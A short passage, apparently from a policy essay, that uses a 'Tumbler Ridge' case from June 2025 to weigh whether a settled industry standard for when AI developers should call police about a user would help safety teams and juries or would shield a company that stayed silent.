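Tumbler Ridge shows the difficulty with both. In June 2025 the industry had no settled standard for when a developer should call the police about a user. A standard would have given the safety team a rule to follow and a jury a rule to apply. But if that rule had required a call only when a user named a victim and a date, a company that followed it could have stayed silent and kept its protection from lawsuits, even if its own staff had urged it to call.
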